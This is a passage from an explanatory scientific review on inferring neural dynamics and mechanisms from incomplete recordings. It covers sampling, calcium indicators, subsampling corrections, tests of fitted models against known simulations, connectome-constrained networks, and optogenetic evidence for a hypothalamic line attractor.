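Barnett and Seth calculated F exactly for a model in which y drives x after a delay of 30 milliseconds. Fluctuations in x and y fade with time constants of 5 and 6 milliseconds. F fell exponentially as the sampling interval grew beyond the delay. At the sampling intervals of functional MRI, practically nothing would be left to detect in this model.

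Sampling faster did not always improve F, which dropped sharply at intervals between 15 and 30 milliseconds. At a 20-millisecond interval, for example, the next value of x depends most strongly on y as it was 10 milliseconds before the latest sample. That moment is midway between two samples of y, and y's fluctuations fade too quickly for either sample to be a good substitute.

Extremely fast sampling also made links difficult to detect. Over a very short interval, y adds little to the prediction of x, and a model needs many past samples to reach back 30 milliseconds. For a recording of fixed length, the best interval was well below the delay but not as short as possible. Simulations with 10,000 eight-second recordings at each interval closely matched the predicted rate of missed links.

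Slow sampling did not create a false influence from x to y in this model, although Barnett and Seth note that it can in more complicated systems. They also expect a mixture of delays, as in real tissue, to blur the dips. They recommend trying several sampling rates, which seems sensible if the analyst corrects for the added chance of finding a false link.

### Slow sensors

Frequent sampling does not help if the sensor is slow. Many neuroscientists record neurons with calcium indicators, molecules that light up when a neuron's calcium level rises after it fires. The light fades more slowly than the activity that caused it.

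Suppose that random input drives a neuron whose activity has a time constant of 100 milliseconds, and that the indicator fades with a time constant of 500 milliseconds. The correlation between the light at two moments t milliseconds apart is

(500e^(−t/500) − 100e^(−t/100)) / 400

This takes about 610 milliseconds to fall to 37 percent, compared with 100 milliseconds for the neuron's own activity. An analyst who ignored the sensor would therefore overestimate the time constant about sixfold.

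A model with two state variables could recover both time constants from a clean recording, but the fit would not show which one belongs to the neuron. The formula stays the same if the two are swapped, so a neuron with a time constant of 500 milliseconds and an indicator with one of 100 milliseconds would give the same curve as the reverse. The experimenter has to measure the indicator's response separately.

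Smoothing distorts the inferred direction of influence less than slow sampling does. Barnett and Seth show that filtering each signal separately does not create false Granger causality if the filter is invertible and uses only past values. Such filtering can still change the measured strength of a real influence and make it harder to detect. Researchers disagree about whether the blood response in functional MRI meets these conditions.

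### Using many lags to correct for missing units

Time can also help with units that are missing from the recording. Wilting and Priesemann (2016), in *Inferring collective dynamical states from widely unobserved systems*, describe a network's total activity A by

average of A(t+1), given A(t) = m·A(t) + h

where h is the average outside input and m is the number of spikes that one spike triggers, on average, in the next step. At m = 0 activity does not propagate at all, and at m = 1 the network is at the edge of instability. With steps of length Δ, the time constant is −Δ/ln m.

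The experimenter records a(t), which on average is a fixed fraction α of A(t). Regressing a(t+k) on a(t) gives the slope

rₖ = b·mᵏ, with b = α² Var(A)/Var(a)

A regression slope is a covariance divided by a variance. The number of active neurons in the sample varies randomly, and the theory assumes that this variation is independent from one moment to the next. The randomness therefore does not affect the covariance, which is α²mᵏ Var(A), but it increases the variance of a. As a result, missing units reduce every slope by the same factor b without changing how quickly the slopes fall as the lag grows.

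With m = 0.98, b = 0.1 and steps of 4 milliseconds, the slope at a lag of one step is 0.098, which on its own suggests a time constant of 1.7 milliseconds. The next two slopes are 0.096 and 0.094. Each is 0.98 times the one before, and that ratio gives the correct time constant of about 200 milliseconds. Keeping only every tenth sample would give the same answer, because the lags would then be 40 milliseconds apart and each slope would be 0.98¹⁰, or about 0.82, times the one before.

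Wilting and Priesemann tested the multi-lag method on a simulated network of 10,000 units with m = 0.99. The one-lag estimate was 0.37 with 100 units recorded, 0.1 with ten and 0.02 with one, while the multi-lag estimate was correct in all three cases. The multi-lag method also worked in a model with deterministic, nonlinear dynamics. On measles reports from Germany, which are nearly complete, the two estimates agreed. After they randomly discarded cases, only the multi-lag estimate stayed the same.

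They then applied it to spikes from the prefrontal cortex of monkeys, the visual cortex of anaesthetized cats and the hippocampus of rats. The estimates of m ranged from 0.963 to 0.998, which correspond to time constants of about 100 to 2,000 milliseconds. These estimates contradict both the view that cortical neurons fire independently and the view that the cortex operates exactly at the edge of instability.

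For 50 neurons in cat visual cortex, the one-lag estimate of m was 0.271 and the multi-lag estimate was 0.984. For single neurons, the median estimates were 0.057 and 0.954. Wilting and Priesemann describe the multi-lag estimates as about the same for any number of neurons, but near m = 1 a small difference in m greatly changes the time constant. With 4-millisecond steps, 0.984 gives a time constant of about 250 milliseconds, and 0.954 gives about 85. The method removes most of the error from missing neurons here, but perhaps not all of it.

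The proof assumes that m is below 1, that the statistics of the activity do not change over time, and that a single exponential describes the decay. Wilting and Priesemann excluded recordings that failed tests of these assumptions. Without such tests, a stimulus that temporarily raises the activity of all neurons can look like a long memory. If the mean activity differs much between trials, *Characterizing spreading dynamics of subsampled systems with non-stationary external input* (2020) recommends calculating the slopes within each trial and then averaging them.

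### Which quantities survive

Sparse sampling in time and missing units damage different quantities:

| Quantity | Sparse samples of every unit | Frequent samples of some units |
|---|---|---|
| Slowest time constant | Survives if activity outlasts the gaps | Survives if one exponential describes the decay and the input is steady |
| Frequency of a rhythm | Known only up to multiples of the sampling rate | Survives if the recorded units share the rhythm |
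| Groups of units that influence one another | Survive if their loop lengths have no common factor | Can be false because of common input |
| Direct connections | Need further assumptions, such as non-Gaussian noise | Generally lost if the sample is fixed |

Time constants are the most robust of these, and using several lags can also correct some overestimates. In the earlier two-unit example, which gave a false time constant of 9τ, the decay of the recorded unit's autocovariance between lags of 2τ and 5τ implies a time constant of 1.3τ, close to the true value of τ.

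In the 500-unit chain, the last unit's decay between lags of 25τ and 50τ still implies a time constant of about 15τ, because unobserved units keep passing activity to it. So even a good estimate of how long activity lasts does not show whether an attractor sustains it.

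## Tests with known equations: good prediction and decoding, wrong mechanism

Two tests from 2026 compared fitted models with simulations whose equations the researchers knew, checking prediction first and mechanism last. In the first test, the recording left out some variables, which the models had to infer. In the second, the recording included every unit, but among the models built without wiring information, the one that predicted best still had the wrong connections.

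### Decoding the gates of a simulated nerve cell

The first test uses the equations that Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published in 1952 for the giant nerve fibre of the squid. The cell's state consists of its voltage and three gating variables, n, m and h, which determine how easily ions cross the membrane. Hodgkin and Huxley could not observe these gates and inferred them from currents. Each gate x follows

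dx/dt = (x∞ − x)/τ

where the voltage determines both the target x∞ and the time constant τ.

Zang and colleagues simulated 2,600 recordings. Some simulated injecting a current and recording the voltage, and the others simulated controlling the voltage and recording the current. The models received only current and voltage. Each model condensed the past 15 milliseconds into a few latent variables and predicted the next 20 milliseconds. The latent variables had the right general form, since each relaxed toward a target that depended on the voltage. The models had to learn the targets, the time constants and the variables' effects on the current.

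The researchers used the true gates only after they had chosen and frozen the models. They fitted a map from each model's latent variables and the voltage to n, m and h. This map works like a probe, although the main version was a cubic polynomial rather than a linear function. They then applied it, without refitting, to new kinds of stimulus, such as slow ramps and mixtures of sine waves.

| Latent variables | Prediction error (fraction of standard deviation) | Spike count exactly right | Gate decoding on new stimuli (R²) |
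|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.63 | 27% | not tested |
| 2 | 0.55 | 27% | not tested |
| 3 | 0.45 | 32% | 0.38 |
| 4 | 0.44 | 37% | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 49% | 0.81 |
| 6 | 0.40 | 52% | 0.84 |

On familiar stimuli, three latent variables were enough to decode the gates with an R² of 0.995, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. But in one training run, a model with a single latent variable reached 0.937. Familiar stimuli move the gates together, so the map can use this correlation to recover most of their values, even though one variable and the voltage can't store three independent gates.

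When the experimenter injected a current, much of the information for decoding m also came from the recorded voltage, which the three-variable models predicted poorly. The map for these models decoded m with an R² of 0.89 from the latent variables and the recorded voltage. R² fell to 0.41 when the predicted voltage replaced the recorded one, and to 0.05 with no voltage.

Extra latent variables helped the map transfer to new stimuli even though they added little variance. In 13 of the 15 models with four to six latent variables, three directions accounted for at least 95 percent of the variance. An analyst who chose the number of latent variables by variance might have discarded the information that made the decoding transfer.

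### Right values, wrong rates

When the experimenter controls the voltage, the map can use the actual voltage instead of a predicted one. In these recordings, the voltage alone predicted m with an R² of 0.976, and adding the latent variables raised this to between 0.992 and 0.994. Zang and colleagues then tested whether the decoded gates also changed at the right rates. They used the chain rule to calculate each decoded gate's rate of change from the rates that the model specifies for its latent variables. For m, the R² between these calculated rates and the true ones was only 0.27 with three latent variables, 0.30 with five and 0.11 with six.

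Accurate values can go with inaccurate rates because of the time constant. Let x be the true gate, x̂ the decoded gate, v̂ the model's rate for the decoded gate, and f(x) = (x∞ − x)/τ the correct rate. The targets and time constants depend only on the voltage, so f(x̂) and f(x) differ by exactly −(x̂ − x)/τ. The error in the rate is therefore

v̂ − f(x) = [v̂ − f(x̂)] − (x̂ − x)/τ

The term in brackets is a residual, the difference between the model's rate and the Hodgkin–Huxley rate at the decoded value. The other term is the error in the decoded value divided by the gate's time constant. If the decoded value is off by 0.01, this term is 0.002 per millisecond when the time constant is 5 milliseconds and 0.2 per millisecond when it is 0.05 milliseconds.

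A fast gate's true rate can also be large, but only until the gate is close to its target. Once m is within 0.01 of the target, an error of 0.01 in the decoded value of m can double the calculated rate or reduce it to zero. The same error hardly affects the decoding score, because m ranges between 0 and 1.

The simulations fit this explanation. In these recordings, m's time constant ranged from 0.008 to 0.5 milliseconds, depending on the voltage. The three-variable models' rates had almost no correlation with the true rates where the time constant was below about 0.16 milliseconds, and a correlation of about 0.75 where it was longer. Decoding was equally accurate in both ranges.

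The three-variable models learned the wrong law of motion for m. Because the division by τ could have exaggerated small decoding errors and made a nearly correct law look wrong, Zang and colleagues removed those errors from the comparison. They started the Hodgkin–Huxley equations from the model's decoded values and compared the next 0.1 milliseconds with the model's own next step. The R² for the change in m was 0.14, compared with 0.91 for n and 0.73 for h. In the models, m relaxed roughly several times too slowly, the same kind of error as the false persistence in the students of non-normal networks.

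The decoded gate also jumped when the experimenter suddenly changed the voltage. A true gate can't jump, because voltage affects only the value it moves toward and how fast it moves. But the map takes voltage as an input, so changing the voltage alone shifted the decoded m by a median of 0.21 to 0.25. The true gate changed by a median of 0.027 in one time step.

### Checks on the test itself

A poor score for the rates could also result from a bad map or an unreasonable test. Zang and colleagues therefore replaced the models' latent variables with the true gates, transformed by a known linear or nonlinear mixing, and repeated the procedure. The R² for m's rates was 0.995 with linear mixing and 0.970 with nonlinear mixing, so the correct law can score well on this test even in different coordinates.

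Fitting the map to the rates as well as the values did not solve the problem. In four models, it reduced the error in the rates only to between 93 and 97 percent of their typical size, about the same error as assuming that the gates never change. Decoding also became worse.

Slow sampling was another possible cause, because m's shortest time constants are below the 0.02 milliseconds between samples. Retraining the models on data sampled twice as often improved prediction and decoding, but with six latent variables the R² for m's rates rose only from 0.05 to 0.09.

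Other kinds of model had the same problem. S4D, a general-purpose sequence model and the best predictor in the comparison, decoded m with an R² of 0.993 on familiar stimuli but reached only 0.41 for its rates.

### Unobserved input

A model can also decode well when it lacks the input that drives the system. Zang and colleagues trained two versions of an autoencoder that searches for simple equations, one with access to the experimenter's commands and one without. With three latent variables, the two versions decoded the gates about equally well on new stimuli, with R² values of 0.735 and 0.740. But when the experimenter controlled the voltage, the version with the commands predicted how its variables changed with an R² of 0.63, while the version without them scored −0.12, which is worse than predicting the average every time.

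If an input is missing from the recording, a fitted model can overestimate how well even a single unit retains its activity. Suppose a unit keeps 0.9 of its activity at each step and receives a constant input of 0.1. Its activity settles at 1. If the recording does not include the input, the best model of the form x(t+1) = a·x(t) has a = 1, which implies that the unit retains all of its activity. A model with the true value, a = 0.9, fits worse because without the input it predicts a decay to 0.35 after ten steps.

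*Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski, 2026) showed the same effect in a simulated larval zebrafish. The fish has a body, cameras for eyes, and a circuit, based on experimental findings, that turns it to follow moving stripes. The researchers recorded all 36 units of interest: eight early visual units, 24 late visual units and four command units that control swimming and turning. They then predicted up to 256 milliseconds of activity.

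With its sensory input removed, the true circuit predicted worse than repeating each unit's last value. The circuit's activity decays without input, but the moving stripes sustained it in the recording. Restoring the input reduced the error to the limit of the computer's numerical precision. Someone who compared models only by how well they predicted activity from past activity would have rejected the correct one.

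This error is more likely with real recordings, because animals also smell, hear and feel things that nobody records. For such data, Lueckmann and colleagues suggest giving a model the recorded activity of sensory neurons and having it predict the activity of neurons downstream, rather than forecasting all activity from its own past.

### False recurrence in the zebrafish model

Even with the sensory input, good predictions did not guarantee the right mechanism. Lueckmann and colleagues had a language model write and revise code for up to 500 candidate models, guided by how well each predicted the recording. They trained the candidates on three patterns of visual motion and held out a fourth for testing. In a second search, they also told the language model which connections exist, but not their signs or strengths.

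They compared the results with the true circuit in two ways. For the connectivity error, they calculated how strongly each unit's next activity depends on every unit's current activity, and measured the total difference from the same dependencies in the true circuit. For the response error, they forced units to be fully active and compared how the activity then decayed.

| Error | Best model, no wiring | Median of top 50, no wiring | Best model, with wiring | Median of top 50, with wiring |
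|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction, familiar stimuli | 0.00005 | 0.00009 | 0.00001 | 0.00004 |
| Prediction, new stimulus | 0.13995 | 0.00833 | 0.00027 | 0.00030 |
| Connectivity | 8.33 | 7.58 | 0.26 | 0.34 |
| Response, resting | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Response, swimming | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.03 |

The best model without wiring information was almost perfect on familiar stimuli, but its error was about 2,800 times larger on the new stimulus. In the true circuit, the late visual units depend only on the current activity of the early ones. The model largely missed these connections and had the late units drive one another instead.

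Such a shortcut can predict well because the circuit changes slowly. The early units move at most 1 percent of the way toward their targets in each millisecond, so the late units' activity is usually almost the same from one step to the next. A late unit's own past therefore predicts its activity nearly as well as the early units that drive it. The recording was complete, but three visual patterns did not vary the activity enough to make the shortcut fail.

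The model with wiring information recovered the signs and relative strengths of the connections from the early to the late units, but its instructions contained more than a list of connections. They specified that the late units do not depend on their own past, which ruled out the false recurrence in advance. The instructions also specified which visual signal drives each early unit and that swimming changes how those units update. A wiring diagram of a real brain would not supply all of this. The task was also easier than it would be with a real recording, because the models had access to all 36 units and to the times when the fish was swimming, so nothing they had to predict was random.

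The tests of connectivity and response also used states unlike those in the training data, such as all 36 units being equally active, so some of the unconstrained model's error may come from extrapolation. Such error matters if the model is meant to describe a mechanism, because a mechanism should also determine what happens in unusual states.

### Checks that don't require the true equations

Experimenters with real recordings can't compare a model's rates or connections with known equations, but they can test the model under new conditions. Such tests would have shown that the mechanism was wrong in the three-variable Hodgkin–Huxley models, whose decoding score fell from 0.995 to 0.38, and in the best unconstrained zebrafish model.

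It would not have exposed every error. On new stimuli, S4D decoded the three gates with an average R² of 0.92, but its R² for m's rates under controlled voltage was only 0.20. In the zebrafish test, the median unconstrained model had an error below 0.01 on the new stimulus, which many experimenters would accept. Yet its connectivity was nearly as wrong as that of the best unconstrained model. Without comparing it with the models from the second search, nobody would know that a much smaller error was possible.

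The Hodgkin–Huxley test therefore counts against inferring dynamics from accurate decoding, and the zebrafish test counts against inferring connectivity from accurate prediction. Neither test shows how often these inferences fail, because each covers only particular models of one simulated system. The models also got some things right. With three latent variables, for example, the Hodgkin–Huxley models reached an R² of 0.90 for n's rates and 0.74 for h's. An experimenter interested only in these slower gates would have drawn mostly correct conclusions.

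### Different mechanisms with equal performance

Training the same kind of network again can also produce a different mechanism. Huang, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, call this solution degeneracy. They trained 3,400 recurrent networks on four tasks: remembering bits, comparing two pulses separated by a delay, producing sine waves and tracking a position. Each of the 68 experimental conditions had 50 networks that started from different random weights. Training stopped once a network reached its task's error threshold, so the networks in a condition performed about equally well.

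Huang and colleagues then measured how the networks differed in dynamics, weights and behaviour. For dynamics, they fitted a linear rule to each network's activity and compared the rules after rotating one to match the other as closely as possible. For weights, they compared the connectivity matrices after finding the best way to pair up the units. For behaviour, they doubled the length of the trials or delays and measured how much the networks' errors varied.

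| Change | Dynamics | Weights | Behaviour on longer trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder task | More alike | Less alike | More alike |
| Stronger feature learning | More alike | Less alike | Less alike |
| Larger network | More alike | More alike | More alike |
| Penalty favouring sparse or low-rank weights | More alike | More alike | More alike |

Feature learning is the extent to which training reshapes a network's internal activity rather than using the random patterns it started with. Stronger feature learning made the networks' dynamics more similar during the training task but their behaviour more varied on longer trials, so networks with similar dynamics in training could still behave differently under new conditions. The result for larger networks applies when feature learning is held constant, because in ordinary training it can weaken as networks grow.

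These measurements show whether a change makes networks more or less alike, but not how many different mechanisms exist, because the scale of the dynamics measure depends on the chosen settings. Huang and colleagues also leave tasks with several clearly distinct solutions to future work.

The finding that harder tasks make dynamics more alike supports the contravariance principle, which holds that the harder a task is, the fewer ways there are to solve it. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves a precise version of this for certain networks that are as small as a task allows: a linear map can convert one network's activity into another's. This gives some reason to expect separately trained models to resemble one another, and perhaps the brain. But a network may be larger than its task requires, and two networks related by a linear map may have different connections. Networks A and B, the earlier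 pair with identical recordings, are related in this way but work differently.

A very simple task can have solutions as different as a line attractor and a chain. Qian and Pehlevan (2026), in *Efficiency and robustness partition the solution space for memory in recurrent networks*, analysed linear networks that receive a brief pulse and must report its size after a delay T. With input weights b, output weights c and time measured in units of the time constant, the only requirement is

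cᵀ e^((W − I)T) b = 1

where W is the connectivity matrix and I is the identity matrix. Many networks satisfy this, and the one that training finds depends on what else it favours. If the weights must be as small as possible and the delay is at least one time constant, the best solution is a single pattern with an eigenvalue just below 1, close to a line attractor. Ordinary gradient descent from small starting weights finds a similar solution.

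If total activity must be minimized, the best solutions instead pass the memory through many patterns and amplify it shortly before the output. In a network of N units, the total squared activity over time cannot be less than T/N, and a suitable chain comes within a factor of about π of this limit. Such networks are more sensitive to noise, so a circuit has to balance saving energy against reliability. A brain that saves energy might therefore use a different mechanism from a network trained on the same task.

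That mechanism would also be easy to misread from the networks' activity. Even in networks with many interacting patterns, most of the variance stayed within a few dimensions. Qian and Pehlevan calculated how much a small change to each pattern during the delay would affect the output. In the networks that used the least activity, the patterns with the most variance did not have the greatest effect on the output.

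## Neural circuits: what a wiring diagram and perturbation add

Neuroscientists often know more about a circuit than just its activity. Electron microscopy can map the connections of every neuron in a small nervous system, and light or electric current can force chosen neurons to fire. Both kinds of knowledge narrow the set of models that fit a recording. That set can be large even when it includes only models that get the dynamics right. Kim, Pereira-Obilinovic and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Connectivity Distributions from Neural Dynamics Using Flows*, note that networks with different connectivity can generate identical dynamics, and that the standard ways of training low-rank networks can produce structure irrelevant to those dynamics.

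The two-unit networks A and B produce identical recordings of unit 1, but a wiring diagram would distinguish them because only B has a connection from unit 1 to unit 2. Suppose an experimenter knows that unit 2 drives unit 1 with strength 1 and that unit 1 does not drive unit 2, but not how much of its own activity each unit keeps. Then only two networks fit the recording of unit 1, instead of infinitely many. One is network A, where unit 1 keeps 0.5 of its activity and unit 2 keeps 0.8. In the other, these values are swapped and unit 2 starts at −0.15.

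### Known wiring, unknown neurons

Real wiring diagrams leave similar gaps, because microscopy shows the synapses but not how strongly each neuron responds to its input. *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks* (Beiran and Litwin-Kumar, 2025) uses a teacher network and a student network with the same connectivity. The student lacks the teacher's single-neuron properties, such as each neuron's gain and its bias, a constant that shifts how easily it responds. Training adjusts these properties until the student reproduces the activity of a sample of the teacher's units.

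Beiran reports in *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks* that wiring alone often does not determine the dynamics, even in networks that perform a specific task. Slow dynamics are an example. If the gain of the self-exciting unit with W = 0.99 is 5 percent lower, the effective strength of its self-connection drops to 0.94 and its memory shrinks from 10 seconds to 1.7. Even a perfect map of the synapses may therefore not show whether the network has a line attractor.

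Recording a small subset of neurons can close this gap. With these recordings, the student in Beiran and Litwin-Kumar's simulations predicted the activity of unrecorded neurons well above chance, while students without the wiring failed. The required sample size depends on the dimensionality of the network's activity, not on the number of neurons in the network. This resembles Gao and Ganguli's result, but their sample reveals the shape of the activity that the neurons share, while a student with the wiring also predicts the activity of individual unrecorded neurons. The theory can rank neurons by how much recording them would improve the predictions, so an experimenter need not choose at random.

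Two of the teachers had wiring from real fruit flies, one from the larva's motor and premotor circuit and the other from the adult's head-direction system, which tracks where the fly is facing. Their activity was still simulated, so the student had the right kind of equation and a wiring diagram without mistakes, neither of which would be available with real recordings.

### The fly visual system without recordings

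Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, used a task instead of the recording. They built a network of 45,669 neurons of 64 types and about 1.5 million connections from the wiring of the fly's motion pathways. Each connection's weight is the product of its number of synapses, a sign and a strength per synapse. All connections between the same two cell types share that strength, and all neurons of one type share a time constant and a resting voltage. This leaves 734 unknown numbers, compared with well over a million if every connection had its own unknown weight.

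The researchers trained 50 such models to estimate motion in video, without using any recorded neural activity, and compared the ten best with 26 experimental studies. Experiments had shown whether each of 32 cell types responds more to brightening or to darkening, and the models' median prediction was right for all 32. The models also correctly predicted that T4 and T5 cells detect motion and that the cells that give them input are not tuned to motion.

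To find out which information mattered, Lappalainen and colleagues removed parts of it:

| Wiring known | Trained on the task | Brightening or darkening | Sensitivity to direction | Preferred direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | Yes | Accurate | Accurate | Accurate |
| All of it | No, random parameters | Accurate | Poor | Poor |
| Connections and signs, no synapse counts | Yes | Accurate | Accurate | Inaccurate |
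| Only which cell types connect | Yes | Poor | Poor | Poor |

Even given the full wiring and the task, the models differed in the direction of motion their T4c cells preferred. In one group, these cells correctly preferred upward motion, and the average task error was 5.297. In a second group they preferred downward motion (5.316), and in a third they had no preference (5.357). The first two errors differ by less than half a percent, which is a weak basis for choosing between opposite mechanisms. Measuring the T4c cells identifies the correct group, whose models also have the right responses in Mi4 and Mi9, two types of cell that inhibit T4. This is what one would expect from Beiran and Litwin-Kumar's theory, in which a few measurements fix much of what the wiring leaves open.

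The fly's sparse wiring probably helped. In simulated networks that classify handwritten digits, models given only the pattern of connections predicted individual units with a median correlation of 0.85 when 10 percent of possible connections existed, but 0.38 when 80 percent did. Adding noisy estimates of the connection strengths raised the correlation above 0.9 at every density.

The comparison with experiments mostly covers cell responses rather than the time constants and synaptic strengths that training produced. The mechanism also has some support, since T4 cells in the best group of models detect motion by combining fast excitation with delayed inhibition from a neighbouring location, as experiments had found. But the model leaves out electrical synapses and neuromodulators, and its parameters may partly compensate for their absence.

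### Rules about wiring, tested with light

No complete wiring diagram exists for the mouse cortex, but biologists know some general rules about how it is wired. *Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations* tested whether such rules help a fitted model predict the effects of perturbations. The earlier example of feedforward and recurrent circuits with nearly identical recordings came from the same paper. In optogenetics, experimenters make chosen neurons sensitive to light and then use light to switch them on or off.

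The researchers fitted two kinds of network to recordings of all 500 neurons in each simulated circuit. One was an ordinary recurrent network, and the other had spiking neurons and three rules for its connections: every neuron is either excitatory or inhibitory, inhibitory neurons connect only within their own brain area, and connections between areas are sparse. They then simulated shining light on one area and measured how much each model's activity in the other area differed from the circuit's.

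| Circuit and model | Distance without light | Distance with light |
|---|---|---|
| Feedforward circuit, ordinary model | 0.16 | 1.15 |
| Feedforward circuit, constrained model | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Recurrent circuit, ordinary model | 0.17 | 1.22 |
| Recurrent circuit, constrained model | 0.18 | 0.28 |

In *Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations*, the ordinary model fitted the undisturbed trials slightly better than the biologically informed one but did far worse on the perturbed trials, so choosing the model with the best fit to undisturbed activity would select the wrong one. The most important constraints were that each neuron is either excitatory or inhibitory and that inhibitory neurons connect only over short distances, while spiking made little difference. Experimenters silence an area by exciting its inhibitory neurons, so a model that wrongly connects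 those neurons to another area will mispredict the effect.

The advantage was smaller in living mice. The researchers fitted networks to 1,500 neurons from six cortical areas, recorded while mice licked to report a whisker touch, and predicted how silencing each area would change the chance of a lick. The average error was 16 percentage points with the constraints and 21 without them. The constrained model still underestimated the effect of silencing three of the six areas. The experiments that silenced areas with light recorded only behaviour, so they could not show whether the model's simulated neural activity was right.

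### The line attractor in the hypothalamus

Perturbation is most useful when two mechanisms produce the same unperturbed activity, as a line attractor and a feedforward chain can. A disputed example comes from neurons in the mouse hypothalamus that can trigger attacks. In *An approximate line attractor in the hypothalamus encodes an aggressive state*, Nair, Karigo and colleagues (2023) fitted latent variable models to the activity of these neurons in six male mice during encounters with other mice. The models switch between several sets of linear dynamics. In the set that was active around attacks, one dimension had an estimated time constant of over 100 seconds, much longer than any other. Activity along this dimension was low while a mouse sniffed an intruder, higher while the mouse mounted it, and highest during attacks. The activity stayed high after the intruder left and faded over tens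 of seconds.

The fit alone is weak evidence for an attractor. Nair and colleagues chose the smallest model that captured 90 percent of the variance, and Qian and colleagues argue that this kind of rule favours attractors. All six mice had a line attractor score above zero, but the score cannot be negative by definition. However, the same method found no line attractor in a nearby region during mating, so it does not always find one. A slowly rising sensory input, or slow activity in another brain region, could also explain the recordings.

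Vinograd, Nair and colleagues tested these explanations directly in *Causal evidence of a line attractor encoding an affective state* (2024). The microscope requires the mouse's head to be fixed, so the mouse could not fight. The researchers instead let it watch other mice fight, which activates many of the same neurons. They fitted a model to the recording, removed the other mice and used light to stimulate five neurons at a time, in two-second pulses 20 seconds apart.

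1. They stimulated neurons that contribute strongly to the slow dimension in eight mice. Activity along this dimension rose with each pulse and decayed slowly, without returning to its starting level before the next. The growth levelled off after the third pulse.
2. They stimulated neurons that contribute to a fast dimension in seven mice. Activity returned to baseline during each pause.
3. They moved the activity along the slow dimension and then stimulated the fast neurons. Activity left the line briefly and came back to the place it had reached, not to the original baseline.
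4. They stimulated neurons that contribute to neither dimension, which produced no activity along either.

No other mouse was present, so rising sensory input cannot explain the accumulation. Untargeted slow neurons more than 50 micrometres away also accumulated the pulses, so the effect was not limited to the stimulated cells. The accumulation could still depend on a loop through another brain region.

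These experiments do not exclude a feedforward chain. In the earlier 100-unit chain, a pulse to the first unit keeps the summed activity up for about ten seconds, and further pulses during that time add to the sum. The effect of a pulse to unit 98 disappears within about a third of a second. Responses add in a linear chain, so a pulse to unit 98 while the memory lasts briefly changes the sum, which then returns to its previous level. The chain therefore passes all three tests of accumulation, decay and return. The third experiment is evidence against some nonlinear alternatives, such as a circuit that returns to a single resting state after any disturbance.

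To retain the first pulse when the third arrives, a chain must hold activity for more than 40 seconds. That would take over 400 links if each lasted 100 milliseconds, but about nine if slow neurotransmission stretched each link to five seconds. Vinograd and colleagues found that slow neurotransmission, together with dense connections, gave the best match in their network models.

Other results favour recurrence. Stimulating single neurons revealed selective functional connections among the slow neurons, and these connections were stronger in mice whose line attractor was more stable. Individual slow neurons also stayed active longer than fast ones, which would not be expected in a chain with one neuron per link. But a chain whose links are patterns spread over many neurons could still show dense connections and persistent cells. A sharper test would be to stimulate different groups of slow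 neurons. In a chain, groups near the end should produce only brief activity, while in a line attractor, all groups that push activity equally far along the line should have equally lasting effects.

A line attractor is now the more likely explanation, mainly because of the connectivity results rather than the return to the line. Nair, Vinograd and colleagues (2025) have since suggested in *The neural computation of affective internal states in the hypothalamus* that approximate line attractors in this region may encode the intensity and duration of internal states more generally.

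### What interventions make identifiable

A separate line of work asks what stimulation can guarantee in theory. An interventional state space model describes a few latent variables x by

x(t+1) = m(t) ∘ g(x(t)) + Bu(t) + noise

Here g is the circuit's own dynamics, u is the stimulation, and B specifies which latent variables the stimulation reaches. The list m contains 0 for each stimulated variable and 1 for the others, and ∘ multiplies entry by entry. A stimulated variable therefore no longer depends on the past, which is known as a hard intervention. The recording is a function f(x) plus noise. Nejatbakhsh and Wang's original 2025 version required linear dynamics, but *Identifying Neural Dynamics Using Nonlinear Interventional State Space Models* allows nonlinear ones.

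The new theorem starts without any stimulation. If two models produce the same distribution of recordings, their latent variables differ only by an affine change of coordinates,

x̂ = Mx + c

with an invertible matrix M. Such a change preserves fixed points and time constants, so identifying a system up to it is enough to tell an attractor from its absence. The theorem requires smooth functions, Gaussian noise that reaches every latent variable, and at least one state at which a small change in any direction affects the next step. It also requires f to be injective, meaning that different latent states never give the same noiseless recording.

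Hard interventions then restrict M. Let D be the diagonal matrix with the entries of m, and D̂ its counterpart in the other model. Comparing the two models under the same stimulation gives

MD = D̂M

An entry of M must therefore be zero whenever it links a stimulated variable in one model to an unstimulated variable in the other. If there are two latent variables and a stimulus reaches only one, M can swap and rescale the variables but cannot mix them. The same holds for a larger system if, for every pair of variables, some stimulus reaches exactly one of the two. The model then shows which latent variable drives which. The result also requires the activity to cover all possible states, so in practice it holds only for the states that the recorded activity visited.

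Partial recording is most likely to break the injectivity condition. Network A fails it when only unit 1 is recorded, because a single reading of unit 1 does not reveal the state of unit 2. A chain of 500 patterns recorded through 25 neurons also fails it. The theorem covers cases where a few latent variables are visible in many channels, and it still requires injectivity when interventions satisfy its other conditions.

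The paper does treat one kind of missing data. Electrical stimulation swamps the channels nearest to it, so researchers mask them, meaning that they leave them out of the fit. The guarantee survives under these conditions:

- The experimenter knows the mask, and it does not depend on the neural activity or the noise.
- The noise is additive and of a suitable kind, such as Gaussian noise that affects every channel.
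- The remaining channels still determine the latent state, and so do the channels that any two masks have in common.
- Every mask comes with some data from moments without stimulation.

Shared channels are necessary because each mask on its own would give a different change of coordinates, and the overlap forces these to agree. In the human recordings, masking removed at most four of 99 channels, so the rest probably determined the state. This is a much smaller loss than in recordings of a cortical circuit, which miss most of its neurons.

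Those recordings came from one epilepsy patient, with 423 trials of stimulation at 50 sites. On new trials at familiar sites, linear and nonlinear models reconstructed the activity equally well, but the nonlinear model better predicted the response from the activity before the pulse. The researchers also withheld one site from training entirely. At that site, the nonlinear model's predictions had a correlation of 0.71 with the recording, compared with 0.37 for the linear model's. This test had only ten trials, and the site was 3.5 millimetres from the nearest one used in training. In recordings from a monkey's prefrontal cortex, the nonlinear model's advantage in free-running prediction was largest on stimulated trials.

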